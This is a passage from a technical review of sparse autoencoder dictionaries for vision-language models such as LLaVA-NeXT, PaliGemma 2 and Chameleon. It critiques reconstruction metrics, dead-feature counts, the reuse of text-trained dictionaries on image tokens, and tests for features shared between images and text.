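Another possibility is that the reconstructions of text tokens were poor even on captions, and the test was too lenient to show it. These dictionaries use only 5 active features per token, and even a poor reconstruction can score well against a zero baseline. Caption loss also doesn't measure how errors compound when the model writes its own answer, because researchers give the model the correct preceding words at every step. Splicing in reconstructions at text tokens while the model writes captions freely would help separate the two explanations. If those captions were also incoherent, the change from captions to questions could not be the whole cause.

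Under either explanation, a good score on held-out captions did not predict whether the model could answer questions with the dictionary spliced in. Anyone who wants to use a dictionary to study question answering therefore has to test it by splicing it in during that task. They also need to report the image-token and all-token results separately, because an average would not accurately describe either.

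### Why low error on image tokens can mislead

Rajaram and colleagues interpret the small loss of accuracy from splicing at image tokens as evidence that the dictionaries represent images well. This evidence is weaker for the deeper layers, because zeroing all image tokens at any layer after the 12th barely changed the coherence of LLaVA-NeXT's descriptions. Three of the five dictionaries are at layers 16, 20 and 24. If the model hardly uses the image tokens there, a dictionary that output only zeros could also pass the image-token test.

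Splicing in reconstructions at the image tokens also leaves unchanged any information the text tokens have already copied from them. The test is more demanding at layer 8, where the model still depends on the image tokens. Image tokens may also be harder to reconstruct that early. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* cites earlier work by Venhoff and colleagues that found higher reconstruction error on image tokens than on text tokens in early layers.

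The zeroing experiment measured only coherence, so a direct control would be to zero the image tokens at each dictionary's layer and measure accuracy on the same benchmarks. If accuracy falls from 50% to 30% with zeros but only to 48% with reconstructions, the dictionary has kept most of the information the model uses on these benchmarks. If accuracy with zeros is also 48%, the comparison can't show whether the dictionary kept that information.

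Loss recovered becomes unstable when zeroing the image tokens barely changes the loss. Suppose the original loss on captions is 1.00, zeroing the image tokens raises it to 1.02, and splicing in the reconstructions raises it to 1.01. Loss recovered is then 50%, but it is a percentage of a difference of only 0.02. If zeroing instead raised the loss to 10.00, as might happen in an early layer, the same spliced loss would give 99.9%.

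Some image tokens may carry little information at any layer. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) identified groups of image tokens in multimodal models that look alike across different images, barely change from layer to layer and receive little attention from text. It calls them "dead tokens", a term unrelated to dead features, which are dictionary entries. A sparse autoencoder could probably reconstruct such tokens with one or two features. Including them would then lower the average squared error on image tokens even if the dictionary had learned nothing about what the images show.

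### Dead features

Templeton and colleagues counted a feature as dead if it stayed inactive over a sample of 10 million tokens. By that test, about 2% of features were dead in their dictionary of 1 million features, 35% in the dictionary of 4 million and 65% in the dictionary of 34 million. Gao and colleagues found that dead features made reconstruction substantially worse.

Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of features were dead without countermeasures. Two changes reduced this to 7%, even in their largest dictionary. One was to initialize each feature's detector to equal its decoder direction, so that the feature starts out responding to the same pattern it adds to the reconstruction.

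The other is the auxiliary loss that Zhang and colleagues later used for their LLaVA-NeXT dictionary. For each token, the autoencoder reconstructs the activation as usual, leaving an error $e = x - \hat{x}$. It then picks the $k_{\mathrm{aux}}$ dead features that respond most strongly to the token and uses them to form a reconstruction $\hat{e}$ of the error. Training adds $\lVert e - \hat{e}\rVert^2$, multiplied by a small weight, to the main loss. This gives the dead features a gradient even though they were not among the $k$ selected for the main reconstruction, and trains them to represent what the live features missed.

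This loss greatly reduces the number of dead features at the scale of a typical VLM. On the text-only model Qwen3-8B, *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) reports close to 0% dead features with the auxiliary loss. Without it, a standard dictionary had 61% at layer 9, 83% at layer 18 and 78% at layer 27. In a VLM, the auxiliary loss may also bias the dictionary towards images, because most of the remaining error comes from image tokens when they make up 90% of the sample.

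The number of features counted as dead depends on the length of the counting window. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which tests sparse autoencoders on artificial data, found more dead features at low L0 even with the auxiliary loss, but many of them did fire, only too rarely for the window. Features for rare concepts in a VLM can easily be miscounted in the same way. At LLaVA-NeXT's maximum of 2,880 tokens per image, 10 million image tokens cover fewer than 3,500 images, so a lighthouse feature could look dead because none of those images contained a lighthouse. Rare text features can also be miscounted, since a window of 10 million tokens that is 90% image tokens contains only 1 million text tokens.

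Counting dead features can also reveal a problem that FVU doesn't show. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) trained dictionaries on a vision transformer. The dictionary trained after block 3 explained 99.98% of the variance in the token that summarises the whole image, but only 0.07% of its features were alive. After block 11, 14.1% were alive. In the early block, the token varied in so few ways that a handful of features could describe it, so the dictionary scored almost perfectly while containing very few visual concepts.

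### Whether a second run finds the same features

If two training runs on the same activations produce different features, a researcher cannot tell which features reflect the VLM and which come from chance in training. Batra and colleagues checked for this in PaliGemma 2 by retraining the dictionaries for eight layers, changing only the random seed and the order of the data. They compared features at the same index in the two runs using the cosine between their decoder directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

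The mean cosine similarity was 0.93, and 84% of features scored 0.9 or higher. Only 0.44% of features, about 72 of the 16,384 in each layer, had their closest match in the other run at a different index. The results hardly varied between layers, with means from 0.928 to 0.937.

But both runs started from the same Gemma Scope dictionary, so entry 500 began with identical weights in each. The two versions would agree even if training had done almost nothing. Training did change most features very little. Batra and colleagues compared their PaliGemma 2 dictionary with its starting point and classed 96% of the features as preserved. The average of 0.93 therefore mostly shows that features with the same starting weights stay similar after a short training run.

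The ten spatial features that the group studied most closely provide better evidence. Nine of them were among the quarter of features in their layer that had rotated furthest from the starting dictionary, yet their mean cosine between the two runs was 0.98, meaning they pointed in nearly the same direction after both. This doesn't show that a dictionary with random starting weights would contain them. To test that, one would train two dictionaries from different random weights and match each feature with its nearest counterpart, regardless of index.

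### What to report

Together, these checks give a short list for anyone publishing or downloading a dictionary:

| Report | What failure looks like |
|---|---|
| FVU for image tokens and text tokens, each relative to its own mean | The pooled FVU is low, but one of the two is close to 1 |
| L0 for each token type | One type needs several times as many features as the other |
| Loss recovered, with the three raw losses | The percentage is high, but the spliced loss is well above the original |
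| Accuracy on the task of interest, spliced at image tokens, text tokens and all tokens | Captions are fine, but answers are incoherent or near chance |
| The same accuracy with image tokens set to zero | Zeroing costs no more than splicing, so the test cannot judge the image features |
| Share of dead features, with the number of image and text tokens checked | Most of the dictionary is unused, or rare features look dead because the sample is small |
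| Agreement between runs, with the starting weights | Runs agree only when they share a warm start |

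## Comparing with dictionaries trained on text alone

A VLM's language layers began as a text-only model, and researchers have already published dictionaries for several of these models, some with labelled features. If those dictionaries still work once the model takes images, there is little reason to train a new one. Published results conflict on whether they do, partly because "trained on text" can mean three different things.

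| Dictionary | Model that supplies the activations | Input during training | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only, base language model | the language model before it learned to take images | text | whether the old features survive new weights and new input together |
| Text-only, VLM | the VLM | text | whether image tokens are a problem even when the weights match |
| Text-position | the VLM | images and text, with only text tokens in the loss | how the model's processing of text has changed |

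Turning a language model into a VLM changes its weights and its input, and both changes affect how well a dictionary from the base language model fits. A dictionary trained on the VLM's activations on text alone already fits the new weights, so if it fails on images, the image tokens are the cause. A dictionary trained at the text positions of inputs with images can show how text tokens behave differently when they can copy information from an image, but a good score at those positions isn't evidence that it works on image tokens.

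### Training on the Pile or on Obelics

For each VLM, Lou and colleagues trained a text-only dictionary on 100,000 samples from the Pile, a large text collection for pretraining language models. They compared it with the multimodal dictionary they had trained on Obelics, using the same layer, width and training settings for both. They also trained a Pile dictionary on Mistral 7B, the base language model of the LLaVA-NeXT model they used.

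The reported reconstruction loss of the Obelics dictionaries was 38.3% of the Pile dictionaries' loss on VLMs and 50.6% on base language models.

It is unclear which loss these percentages compare. Lou and colleagues define reconstruction loss as the squared error between an activation and its reconstruction. But their bar charts also include the original model, and they put the largest gap between it and the Obelics dictionary at 67.28%. An unaltered activation has a squared error of zero, so a percentage increase over it would be undefined. The charts therefore probably show the model's next-token loss after splicing. If the original loss were 2.0, a 67% increase would give the Obelics dictionary a loss of 3.35, and the ratio of 38.3% would then give the Pile dictionary a loss of 8.75, which would mean it severely damages the model. If the percentages compare squared errors instead, the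 damage could be much smaller.

The charts support the order, since the Obelics dictionary did better than the Pile dictionary in every setting. On Chameleon and its variant Anole, the Pile dictionary did worse than setting all activations to zero. Lou and colleagues don't specify which VLMs the 38.3% covers, and if it includes those two, it overstates the gap for LLaVA-NeXT alone.

The 50.6% figure is harder to explain because it concerns a model that takes no images. Learning to reconstruct image tokens should not make a dictionary twice as good on text. Obelics and the Pile contain different text, so the result may depend on which text the test used. The Obelics dictionary also had more active features on LLaVA-NeXT, which makes reconstruction easier. Training a third dictionary on Obelics with the images removed, at the same L0, would isolate the effect of images.

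The Pile dictionary trained on Mistral and the one trained on LLaVA-NeXT had nearly the same loss on every task and on both models. This is the cleanest result in the experiment, because the data and settings were identical and only the model's weights differed. So at layer 16, multimodal training seems to have changed the processing of text too little to make much difference to a dictionary. Kissane and colleagues had found much the same for base models and their chat versions, where most dictionary features carry over. For LLaVA-NeXT, a public dictionary of the base model is about as good as a text-only dictionary trained on the VLM itself, and both fall short because neither has been trained on image tokens.

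### Why the text-trained dictionary broke down on Chameleon

The L0 values vary far more between models than the losses do:

| Model | Dictionary trained on the Pile | Dictionary trained on Obelics |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 94.5 | 192.5 |
| Chameleon-7B | 24,757.6 | 50.1 |
| Anole-7B | 62.1 | 50.1 |

On LLaVA-NeXT, the Obelics dictionary used twice as many features per token as the text-only dictionary, which explains part of its advantage in reconstruction. Lou and colleagues suggest that the image tokens account for the extra features.

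On Chameleon, the Pile dictionary activated 19% of its 131,072 features on an average token, or six times the number of dimensions in the residual stream. Lou and colleagues attribute this to image tokens, which were absent from the dictionary's training data. An L1 penalty doesn't cap the number of active features. It only discourages features from activating on the training data, so many may activate on unfamiliar activations.

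The toy dictionary from the first section shows how a reconstruction can be worse than all zeros. If an image token had the activation (10, 10, 10, 10), far larger than anything in training, dog, ball, car and handwriting would each fire at 9 and grass at 19, while the sixth feature would stay inactive. Their sum is 18.5 in every coordinate, which gives a squared error of 289, against 400 for all zeros. Adding a seventh feature, lawn, with the same direction as grass raises the sum to 28 and the squared error to 1,296. Each activation is reasonable by itself, but overlapping features all add their share of the same component, and with thousands of them the total is far too large.

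The two architectures probably differ because of how their image tokens are produced. LLaVA's projector was first trained to produce vectors that a frozen text model could use. Chameleon learned image codes and text together, without such a stage, so its image tokens can occupy parts of the residual stream that text never uses. Depth could also contribute, since the Chameleon dictionaries are at layer 8 and the LLaVA-NeXT dictionaries at layer 16.

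Anole doesn't fully fit this explanation. It is Chameleon with image generation unlocked, so it takes the same kind of image tokens. Its Pile dictionary had an ordinary L0 of 62.1, but the dictionary's reconstruction was worse than replacing the activations with zeros. The architecture alone therefore doesn't explain the explosion on Chameleon, and a text-trained dictionary can have a normal L0 and still fail on images.

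### Reading image tokens layer by layer

Lou and colleagues' dictionaries cover one layer per model. Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, tested a base model's dictionaries at every layer. They connected a frozen CLIP to a frozen Gemma-2-2b-it, a small instruction-tuned model from Google, by training a linear projector between the two on the LLaVA-1.5 training data.

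Freezing Gemma keeps changes in its weights from affecting the comparison. The public Gemma Scope dictionaries, which Google trained on Gemma before instruction tuning, should fit this VLM's text about as well as they fit the text-only chat model. But freezing Gemma also makes the VLM weaker. On POPE, which asks yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture, it was right 73% of the time, compared with 87% for LLaVA-1.5.

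At each of Gemma's 26 layers, Venhoff and colleagues ran 5,000 examples and measured the dictionary's squared error on the 256 image tokens, along with the share of its features that fired. For comparison, they gave the same model a text-only version of each example, with the written answer in place of the image.

They also checked whether the features matched the images. They first discarded features that fired on more than 5% of the images or more than 0.5% of the text used for labelling. Then, for each of 1,000 examples, they took the three strongest remaining features across all image tokens and asked GPT-4o whether any of the three labels strongly matched something in the picture.

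Error, sparsity and label match all converged at around layer 18. In earlier layers, the dictionary reconstructed image tokens poorly and the labels seldom matched the picture. The label test is lenient, since one good match in three is enough, but error and sparsity don't depend on GPT-4o's judgement and changed at about the same depth.

Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, repeated the measurements with more models. Image tokens again came to resemble text in the later layers of Gemma models, but not in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The finding that text features can be used to interpret images in late layers therefore applies to Gemma, not to VLMs in general.

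Kravets and colleagues then added the text dictionary's reconstruction error on the image tokens to the projector's training loss, so that the projector learned to produce vectors the dictionary could reconstruct. The image tokens then aligned with the text features from the start in every model. Low error was expected because the training minimised it. Better evidence is that the strongest labels matched the picture three times as often on average, and that the Llama-based VLM improved on most benchmarks. Llama's text features could represent a good deal of what is in a picture, but ordinary training had not required the projector to use them.

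The late alignment in Gemma may also make text-trained dictionaries less useful for explaining a VLM's answers. When Rajaram and colleagues zeroed LLaVA-NeXT's image tokens after layer 12 of 32, the output stayed coherent. Layer 18 of 26 in Gemma is proportionally much deeper. None of these studies tested whether Gemma's output also stays coherent without image tokens in its later layers. If it does, text-trained dictionaries match image tokens best in layers where the model has largely stopped using them.

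### Dolphins, clouds and cloud computing

Chen, Gallifant and colleagues looked at what the text features respond to, in an Alignment Forum post that they describe as a work in progress. They took a LLaVA-style model built on Gemma 2B and applied dictionaries of 16,384 features trained on Gemma 2B alone. The pictures came from CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes of everyday things, and the group used 100 pictures per class. After dropping features that turned up more than 1,000 times, they listed the most common ones for each class. For two of the classes, the top feature at each layer was:

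| Layer | Pictures of dolphins | Pictures of clouds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | cooking recipes and server deployment (30 of 100) | possessive pronouns (4 of 100) |
| 6 | a book called *The Blue Zones* (25) | weather conditions (24) |
| 10 | underwater animals and marine research (88) | aerial activities (62) |
| 12 | ocean animals and their habitats (77) | divine creation and celestial glory (92) |

Although the labels come from text, the dolphin feature is clearly about sea animals by layer 10. Venhoff and colleagues found a similar result in Gemma, though later in the network.

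The cloud pictures show the limits of such labels. At layer 12, the second most common feature was active for 89 of the 100 pictures and had the label "cloud computing and infrastructure". The feature probably stands for the word "cloud" in general, and the text used to label it happened to be about computing. In a dictionary trained on the instruction-tuned Gemma, the top feature for the same pictures was the word "cloud" in various contexts.

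Chen and colleagues also trained a linear classifier to predict the class from the features. They pooled each feature's activations over the 576 image tokens and, in some runs, reduced them to roughly on or off. Layer 10 did better than layers 6 and 17. They scored performance by macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1, balances precision and recall, and counts every class equally. The image encoder alone scored 0.85 and LLaVA itself 0.83, and the text features came close to the encoder.

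This shows that the information is present, but not that the text dictionary is responsible for the result. The group's baseline without a dictionary scored 0.48, but it used only the end-of-image token, while the features used all 576 patches. A fairer baseline would pool the raw activations over the same patches. Another would replace the dictionary with random detectors, since 16,384 arbitrary functions of the image tokens might also separate dolphins from skyscrapers. The labels in the table don't have this problem, so they are better evidence that the features keep their meaning from text to images.

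### A good label with a bad reconstruction

Lou and colleagues found that text-trained dictionaries reconstruct image tokens poorly, while Chen and colleagues found that text-trained features recognise what is in a picture. Both can be true of the same dictionary. For example, if the toy model had a fifth dimension that only image tokens use, a dog patch might have the activation (2, 0, 0, 0, 6). The dictionary's dog feature would fire at 1 and no other feature would fire, but the reconstruction would miss the 6 because the dictionary's directions have no component in the fifth dimension.

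This is a perfect label but a very poor reconstruction. The output, (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), leaves 37 of the activation's squared length of 40 unexplained. The missing part may be something the model needs, such as the patch's position or colour, or an offset common to all image tokens that carries little information. We can't tell which from the reconstruction error.

A feature that fires on dogs is enough to tell whether the model represents a dog. Replacing the model's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction, or claiming to list everything the model represents at a patch, also requires a low reconstruction error on image tokens.

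### Four ways to adapt a text dictionary

The warm-started dictionaries of Batra and colleagues are a middle course between reusing a text dictionary and training a new one. The group put the loss on all tokens, on image tokens only or on text positions only, and trained a randomly initialised dictionary on all tokens as a control. An earlier paper by members of the same group, *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, gives the errors for LLaVA-MORE:

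| Tokens in the loss | Starting weights | Training tokens | Mean FVU | Highest FVU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text positions | Llama Scope | 3.2 million | 0.005 | 0.037 |
| All | Llama Scope | 31.6 million | 0.032 | 0.123 |
| Image | Llama Scope | 28.4 million | 0.037 | 0.123 |
| All | random | 31.6 million | 0.050 | 0.198 |

The fairest comparison in the table is between the two dictionaries trained on all tokens, because they used the same data. The one initialized from Llama Scope ended with about a third less error, so text features were a useful starting point even for a sample that is 90% image tokens.

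The score of 0.005 for text positions, which looks like the best result, probably reflects an easier task. Llama Scope had already learned to reconstruct text. The 3.2 million text tokens also average about 64 per image-question pair, many more than a short question needs, so much of the text must be formatting repeated in every sample. If each score covers only the positions in that dictionary's loss, the scores in the table were measured on different activations.

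Batra and colleagues then measured how far each feature's decoder direction had turned during this training, using the cosine between the directions before and after. In LLaVA-MORE, the text-position dictionaries stayed close to Llama Scope at every layer. The dictionaries trained on image tokens or on all tokens turned far from it in the early layers and stayed close only in the deeper ones. This resembles what Venhoff and colleagues saw in Gemma, where image tokens fit the text features poorly in early layers and better in later ones, but it is somewhat at odds with the Llama result of Kravets and colleagues. One difference is that LLaVA-MORE's developers fine-tuned the language model along with the projector, while Kravets and colleagues kept theirs frozen.

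The randomly initialised dictionary had cosines near zero throughout. We can't infer anything about its features from this, because without a warm start there is no reason to expect the same entry to hold the same feature in both dictionaries.

### How many features did multimodal training change?

Batra and colleagues use the text-position dictionaries to find the features that multimodal training altered. The approach is called stage-wise model diffing. One continues training a dictionary on a later version of the model and looks for features that have moved. They call a feature "adapted" if it meets two conditions:

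- its cosine with the original direction is in the lowest 25%
- its average squared activation on runs with images, which they call visual energy, is above a small cut-off

This rule classifies about 5% of features as adapted in LLaVA-MORE, 20% in PaliGemma 2 and 13% in InternVL3.5. These percentages don't show that multimodal training changed four times as much of PaliGemma 2 as of LLaVA-MORE.

The first condition always selects a quarter of the dictionary, even if multimodal training changed nothing, so the share can never exceed 25%. About a fifth of that quarter has visual energy in LLaVA-MORE, four fifths in PaliGemma 2 and just over half in InternVL3.5.

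Batra and colleagues note that nearly half of all features have zero visual energy. If the other half were spread evenly, with no link to rotation, the rule would select about 13% of the dictionary, which is the figure for InternVL3.5. This check is rough, since the proportion may differ between models and the cut-off also removes some weakly active features. But it shows that the 13% figure is not evidence that the features that rotated are also the ones that respond to images.

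Many features could count as rotated because of chance differences between training runs. In PaliGemma 2, the cutoff for the lowest quarter is a cosine of 0.881, and about 16% of features scored below 0.9 between the two training runs with different seeds.

It is possible to put a bound on this. Suppose that in both runs a feature ends at cosine $c$ to its starting direction, and that the two movements are unrelated. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two unrelated movements are nearly perpendicular, so the cosine between the two end points is about

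$$c \times c = c^2$$

For a feature at the cut-off, that is 0.881² ≈ 0.78. If the whole lowest quarter had moved at random, 25% of features would score below 0.78 between the two runs, but only about 16% scored below even 0.9. So at least 9% of all features must have been in the lowest quarter and moved in a similar direction both times, while the movement of up to 16% could be mostly noise. This assumes that the eight layers in the seed test are typical of all 26. The ten spatial features that the group studied in detail turned the same way in both runs, so their movement was clearly not noise.

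Features may move consistently across runs for reasons other than multimodal training, because the two dictionaries were trained on different data as well as different models. Gemma Scope was trained on general text, and the adapted dictionary was trained on short, fixed-format questions about pictures. Some features would probably shift towards that format even in a model that had never been trained on images. A simple control would be to continue training the base dictionary on the base language model's activations for the same questions, without the pictures, and subtract the resulting movement.

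In their second count, Batra and colleagues found far fewer changed features. They looked for each PaliGemma 2 feature's closest match anywhere in Gemma Scope, and classed 96% of the features as preserved, 3.36% as rotated in place and 0.23% as new. They don't give the cosine thresholds for these classes. Still, even if every rotated or new feature were also among the adapted ones, more than 80% of the adapted features would be classed as preserved in the second count.

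Visual energy is a loose criterion as well. A feature that fires on the word "what" in every question has visual energy, because the measurement takes place on runs with images. Batra and colleagues acknowledge this and tested it by keeping the text and swapping the picture, for the features they had selected as relevant to spatial questions, reading text in images, and safety:

| Features selected for | Another picture | Blank picture | Random noise |
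|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial relations | −7.2% | −8.3% | −13.2% |
| Safety | −4.2% | −21.8% | −8.6% |
| Reading text in images | −16.6% | −36.8% | −28.7% |

The numbers are changes in average activation, and all of them are negative, so the picture matters. But the spatial features stayed above 90% of their original level when the picture was blank, so the question text seems to drive most of their activation. These may well be features for spatial words that multimodal training has connected to the image.

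The adapted set still has some value as a first filter, because features that passed it and several further tests affected spatial answers when the group removed them. But 20% is far too high an estimate of how much multimodal training changed PaliGemma 2. The 3.6% of features that were rotated or new is a better starting point, at least until someone runs the control without pictures.

### What public text-trained suites are good for

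Llama Scope covers Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma Scope covers Gemma 2 models, and Qwen-Scope, which Alibaba's Qwen team released in April 2026, covers Qwen models. The dictionaries Batra and colleagues took from them were trained on activations from base language models that accept only text, so their training data contained no image tokens.

Dictionaries trained on text alone are safest to use on a VLM's text tokens. The Mistral and LLaVA-NeXT dictionaries performed about the same, which suggests that little is lost there, as long as the VLM's language layers came from the model that the suite covers. The FVU on text tokens from runs with images is still worth measuring, because those tokens contain information that could not be present in a text-only run.

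Text dictionaries are also good starting weights. Kravets and colleagues argue against adapting them to images because Gemma Scope took about 20% of GPT-3's training compute, and relabelling the features for Gemma-2-2B alone would take around half a million requests to a language model. But the compute figure is for building the suite rather than adapting it, and Batra and colleagues needed only eight GPUs to adapt theirs. Relabelling is a more serious objection. If 96% of features really are preserved, most of the old labels might still apply, but somebody would have to check a sample of them first.

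Using a text-trained suite to read image tokens is riskier. It can work in the later layers of Gemma-based VLMs, but in Llama-based ones it may not work at any layer unless the projector has been trained for it. Plotting the error separately for image and text tokens at each layer will show which case applies. Labels also need checking against images, because a feature labeled "cloud computing" from text may respond to photos of the sky.

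A feature may also identify an object correctly but fire in the wrong part of the image. Kravets and colleagues checked whether the image token where a feature fired most strongly was inside the box that human annotators had drawn around the object. They used Gemma-2-2b-it with a projector trained to fit the text dictionary. The token was inside the box 20% of the time with CLIP as the image encoder, 70% with I-JEPA and 93% with DINOv2. I-JEPA and DINOv2 learn from images without captions. LLaVA uses CLIP, so a "cat" feature on one of its background patches may be responding to a cat elsewhere in the photo.

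Dictionaries trained on text alone are unsuitable for splicing at image tokens unless they are adapted. They are also poor for finding things that text rarely describes, such as a particular texture or a position in the frame, because training on text did not reward learning entries for them. Models like Chameleon, which learned images and text together, have no earlier text-only version whose dictionaries could be reused.

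## Measuring how many features respond to both images and text

The dolphin feature that Chen and colleagues found came from a dictionary trained on text, yet it fired on photos of dolphins. If a dictionary has many shared features like this one, the VLM probably represents a concept in similar ways whether it appears in a picture or in words. But researchers have no agreed rule for deciding which features are shared, and for a single dictionary the answer can be anywhere from 0.5% to 90%. They use four tests, which run roughly from loosest to strictest:

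1. **Firing on both.** Run the VLM on pictures with text. Count a feature if it is active on at least one image token and at least one text token.
2. **Similar activations.** Collect the image tokens and the text tokens on which the feature is most active. Measure how similar their residual-stream vectors are.
3. **Descriptions matched by a person.** Show someone the feature's image examples and its text examples separately. Ask for a description of each, and then ask whether the two descriptions match.
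4. **Descriptions matched by a model.** Have an explainer model write the two descriptions and a text encoder turn them into vectors. Count the feature if the cosine between the vectors is above a threshold.

The order is only approximate, because the person running the machine-matched test chooses its threshold, and a low threshold can make the test looser than the human version.

### Firing on both kinds of token

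Lou and colleagues apply this test to one input at a time. They count the features that are active on at least one of its text tokens and at least one of its image tokens. They call this count co-occurring L0.

A dictionary's features pass the test more easily as the sample grows. Suppose a grass feature fires by mistake on one text token in 100,000. It probably won't fire on any in a sample of 10,000 text tokens, so it counts as an image feature. In a sample of 10 million, it will fire about 100 times and count as shared.

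*Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measures the overlap between text and speech, rather than text and images, in the language model inside CosyVoice3, which takes in text tokens and produces speech tokens. At the embedding output, before the first layer, 42.6% of features fired on both text and speech. The share peaked at 47.3% at layer 12 of 24. The paper interprets the high starting value as a sign that the residual stream is multimodal from the beginning. But at the embedding output, each vector is only its token's entry in a lookup table, so no information has passed between text and speech. The 42.6% more likely means that firing on both is an easy test to pass.

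Comparing the rates at which a feature fires on image tokens and on text tokens removes the dependence on sample size. Raw counts would be misleading because there are so many more image tokens. If each input has 576 image tokens and 30 text tokens, a feature that fires on 1% of each kind will have 95% of its firings on image tokens.

### Similar activations: the cross-modal weight

Lou and colleagues also score how alike a feature's two sides are. They run the VLM on a small sample of the data and keep every token on which the feature's activation is above a small bound. From these they take the $K$ text tokens and the $K$ image tokens with the highest activations, pair them by rank, and average the cosines. The cross-modal weight of feature $k$ is:

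$$\omega_k = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \frac{t_i \cdot v_i}{\lVert t_i\rVert\,\lVert v_i\rVert}$$

Here $t_i$ is the residual-stream vector at the text token with the $i$-th highest activation, and $v_i$ is the same for image tokens. The weight has no built-in cut-off, so counting features with it requires choosing one. Lou and colleagues use it to rank training data.

The formula compares whole activations, although a feature responds to only one part of them, so the score can be too high or too low. In the toy model with a fifth dimension that only image tokens use, a dog patch has the activation (2, 0, 0, 0, 6). If the word "dog" has (2, 0, 0, 0, 0), the dog feature fires equally strongly on both, but their cosine is only 0.32.

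Now suppose that every token, whatever it represents, has a 6 in the fifth dimension. The word "car" would be (0, 0, 2, 0, 6), and its cosine with the dog patch would be 0.9. A feature that fired on both pictures of dogs and the word "car" would get a far better score than the real dog feature did. Subtracting the average image activation from the image tokens and the average text activation from the text tokens before taking cosines would reduce both problems.

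There is some evidence that raw cosines miss shared content in real models too. In *Through the LENS*, Kachko, Lapid and colleagues (2026) gave LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL-8B a photo from each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, the class name as text, and a picture of the written name. They checked whether the most similar vector from another kind of input came from the same class. In several middle-layer comparisons, raw activations were right only 0.4% to 0.7% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing. When they instead described each activation by its cluster and its position within that cluster, accuracy stayed above 27%. The raw vectors therefore contained information about the class, but the angles between them barely reflected it.

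Lou and colleagues tested their weight by dropping patches from ImageNet photos and measuring how well the model still classified them. Accuracy stayed close to 70% when they kept the quarter of patches whose features had the highest total weight, but also when they kept the patches with the most active features. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the weight picks out anything specific to shared features. Lou and colleagues acknowledge they have not worked out the mathematical relationship between their similarity scores, co-occurring features and the model's performance.

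### Descriptions matched by a person

Rajaram and colleagues had people judge features from their five LLaVA-NeXT dictionaries. For each feature, they sorted the activations on captioned ShareGPT4V images into ten groups from weakest to strongest, separately for image tokens and text tokens. A rater looked at both sets of examples and described each set or marked it as uninterpretable. The feature counted as multimodal if the rater said the two descriptions matched. Including weak activations is a strength of this design, because a feature that looks consistent in its five strongest examples may not look consistent in the rest.

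The share of multimodal features rose with depth. The share of multimodal neurons also rose, which suggests that the increase comes from the model and not from how the dictionaries were trained. Far more neurons than dictionary features responded only to text.

The study is small, with 25 dictionary features at each of the five layers. If the true share at a layer is $p$, the standard error of a share estimated from $n$ features is:

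$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 25 features per layer, the standard error of the measured share is 10 percentage points when half of the features are multimodal, and less for shares closer to 0% or 100%. A measured share of 40% could easily come from a true share of 25% or 55%. The difference between two layers has a standard error of up to 14 points. Fitting a line through all five layers uses more of the data, but the estimated rise from layer 8 to layer 24 would still have a standard error of about 13 points.

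The comparison with neurons has the same problem. The dictionary features were only slightly more interpretable, and pooled over the five layers, the standard error of that difference is up to 5 or 6 points, so the advantage could be due to chance.

The number of neurons is unclear. The paper lists 25 features and 50 neurons from each of five layers, which makes 375, but it gives the total as 250. That total would be correct if there were 25 neurons per layer, and the neuron results would then be as uncertain as the feature results.

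The group's zeroing experiment suggests that the model hardly uses image tokens in layers 16 to 24, so the features there may be more shared than those in earlier layers but matter less to the model's answers.

### Descriptions matched by a model

Rating by hand is too slow for a dictionary of 131,072 features. In *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models*, Lanza, Lee and Wermter (2026) automated the comparison for the first 5,000 features of the dictionary that Zhang and colleagues trained on LLaVA-NeXT-8B. For each feature, they took the five samples with the highest average activation over image tokens and the five with the highest average over text tokens. An explainer model wrote a description of each set, or a note that it had found no common concept. CLIP and ALIGN, a similarly trained model, then turned both descriptions into vectors.

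A feature counted as multimodal if the cosine similarity between its descriptions was above 0.8 under both CLIP and ALIGN. Otherwise, it was labelled textual or visual, depending on which description fitted its examples better. This gave 2,291 textual features, 470 visual ones and 132 multimodal ones. The remaining 2,107 features, or 42% of the sample, got no label.

Lanza and colleagues also tried other thresholds on 249 features. These are probably all the features that had a description on both sides, since they include all 132 that passed at 0.8. The table gives the numbers that passed, with the shares worked out for three possible denominators:

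| Similarity threshold | Features that pass | Share of all 5,000 | Share of the 2,893 with a label | Share of the 249 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 223 | 4.5% | 7.7% | 90% |
| 0.8 | 132 | 2.6% | 4.6% | 53% |
| 0.9 | 23 | 0.5% | 0.8% | 9% |

The same dictionary, with the same descriptions, can therefore be called 0.5% or 90% multimodal, depending on two choices unrelated to the VLM. The percentage of all 5,000 features estimates how much of the dictionary is demonstrably shared between images and text. The percentage of the 249 features with two descriptions estimates how often those descriptions agree. Reporting only one of these percentages can easily mislead readers.

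Sampling error affects the estimate much less than the choice of threshold does. The order of features in a dictionary is arbitrary, so the first 5,000 are effectively a random sample. At the 0.8 threshold, this sample gives an estimate of about 3,500 multimodal features in the whole dictionary, give or take 300. Other thresholds give about 600 or about 5,800.

The data used to find examples matter more. Lanza and colleagues repeated the analysis for the first 1,000 features, using questions about COCO photos instead of the LLaVA-NeXT instruction data. The number of multimodal features fell from 19 to 9, and the number of visual features fell from 85 to 57. The features were the same, so either the new samples contained worse examples of some concepts or the explainer described them differently.

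The labelling method also affects the count, because a feature without both an image description and a text description can't be counted as multimodal. Zhang and colleagues' method had found visual concepts for 1,391 of the same 5,000 features, while Lanza and colleagues labelled only 602 as visual or multimodal. Lanza and colleagues argue that their labels fit the images better. Still, they might have classed some of their textual features as multimodal if the explainer had produced a visual description.

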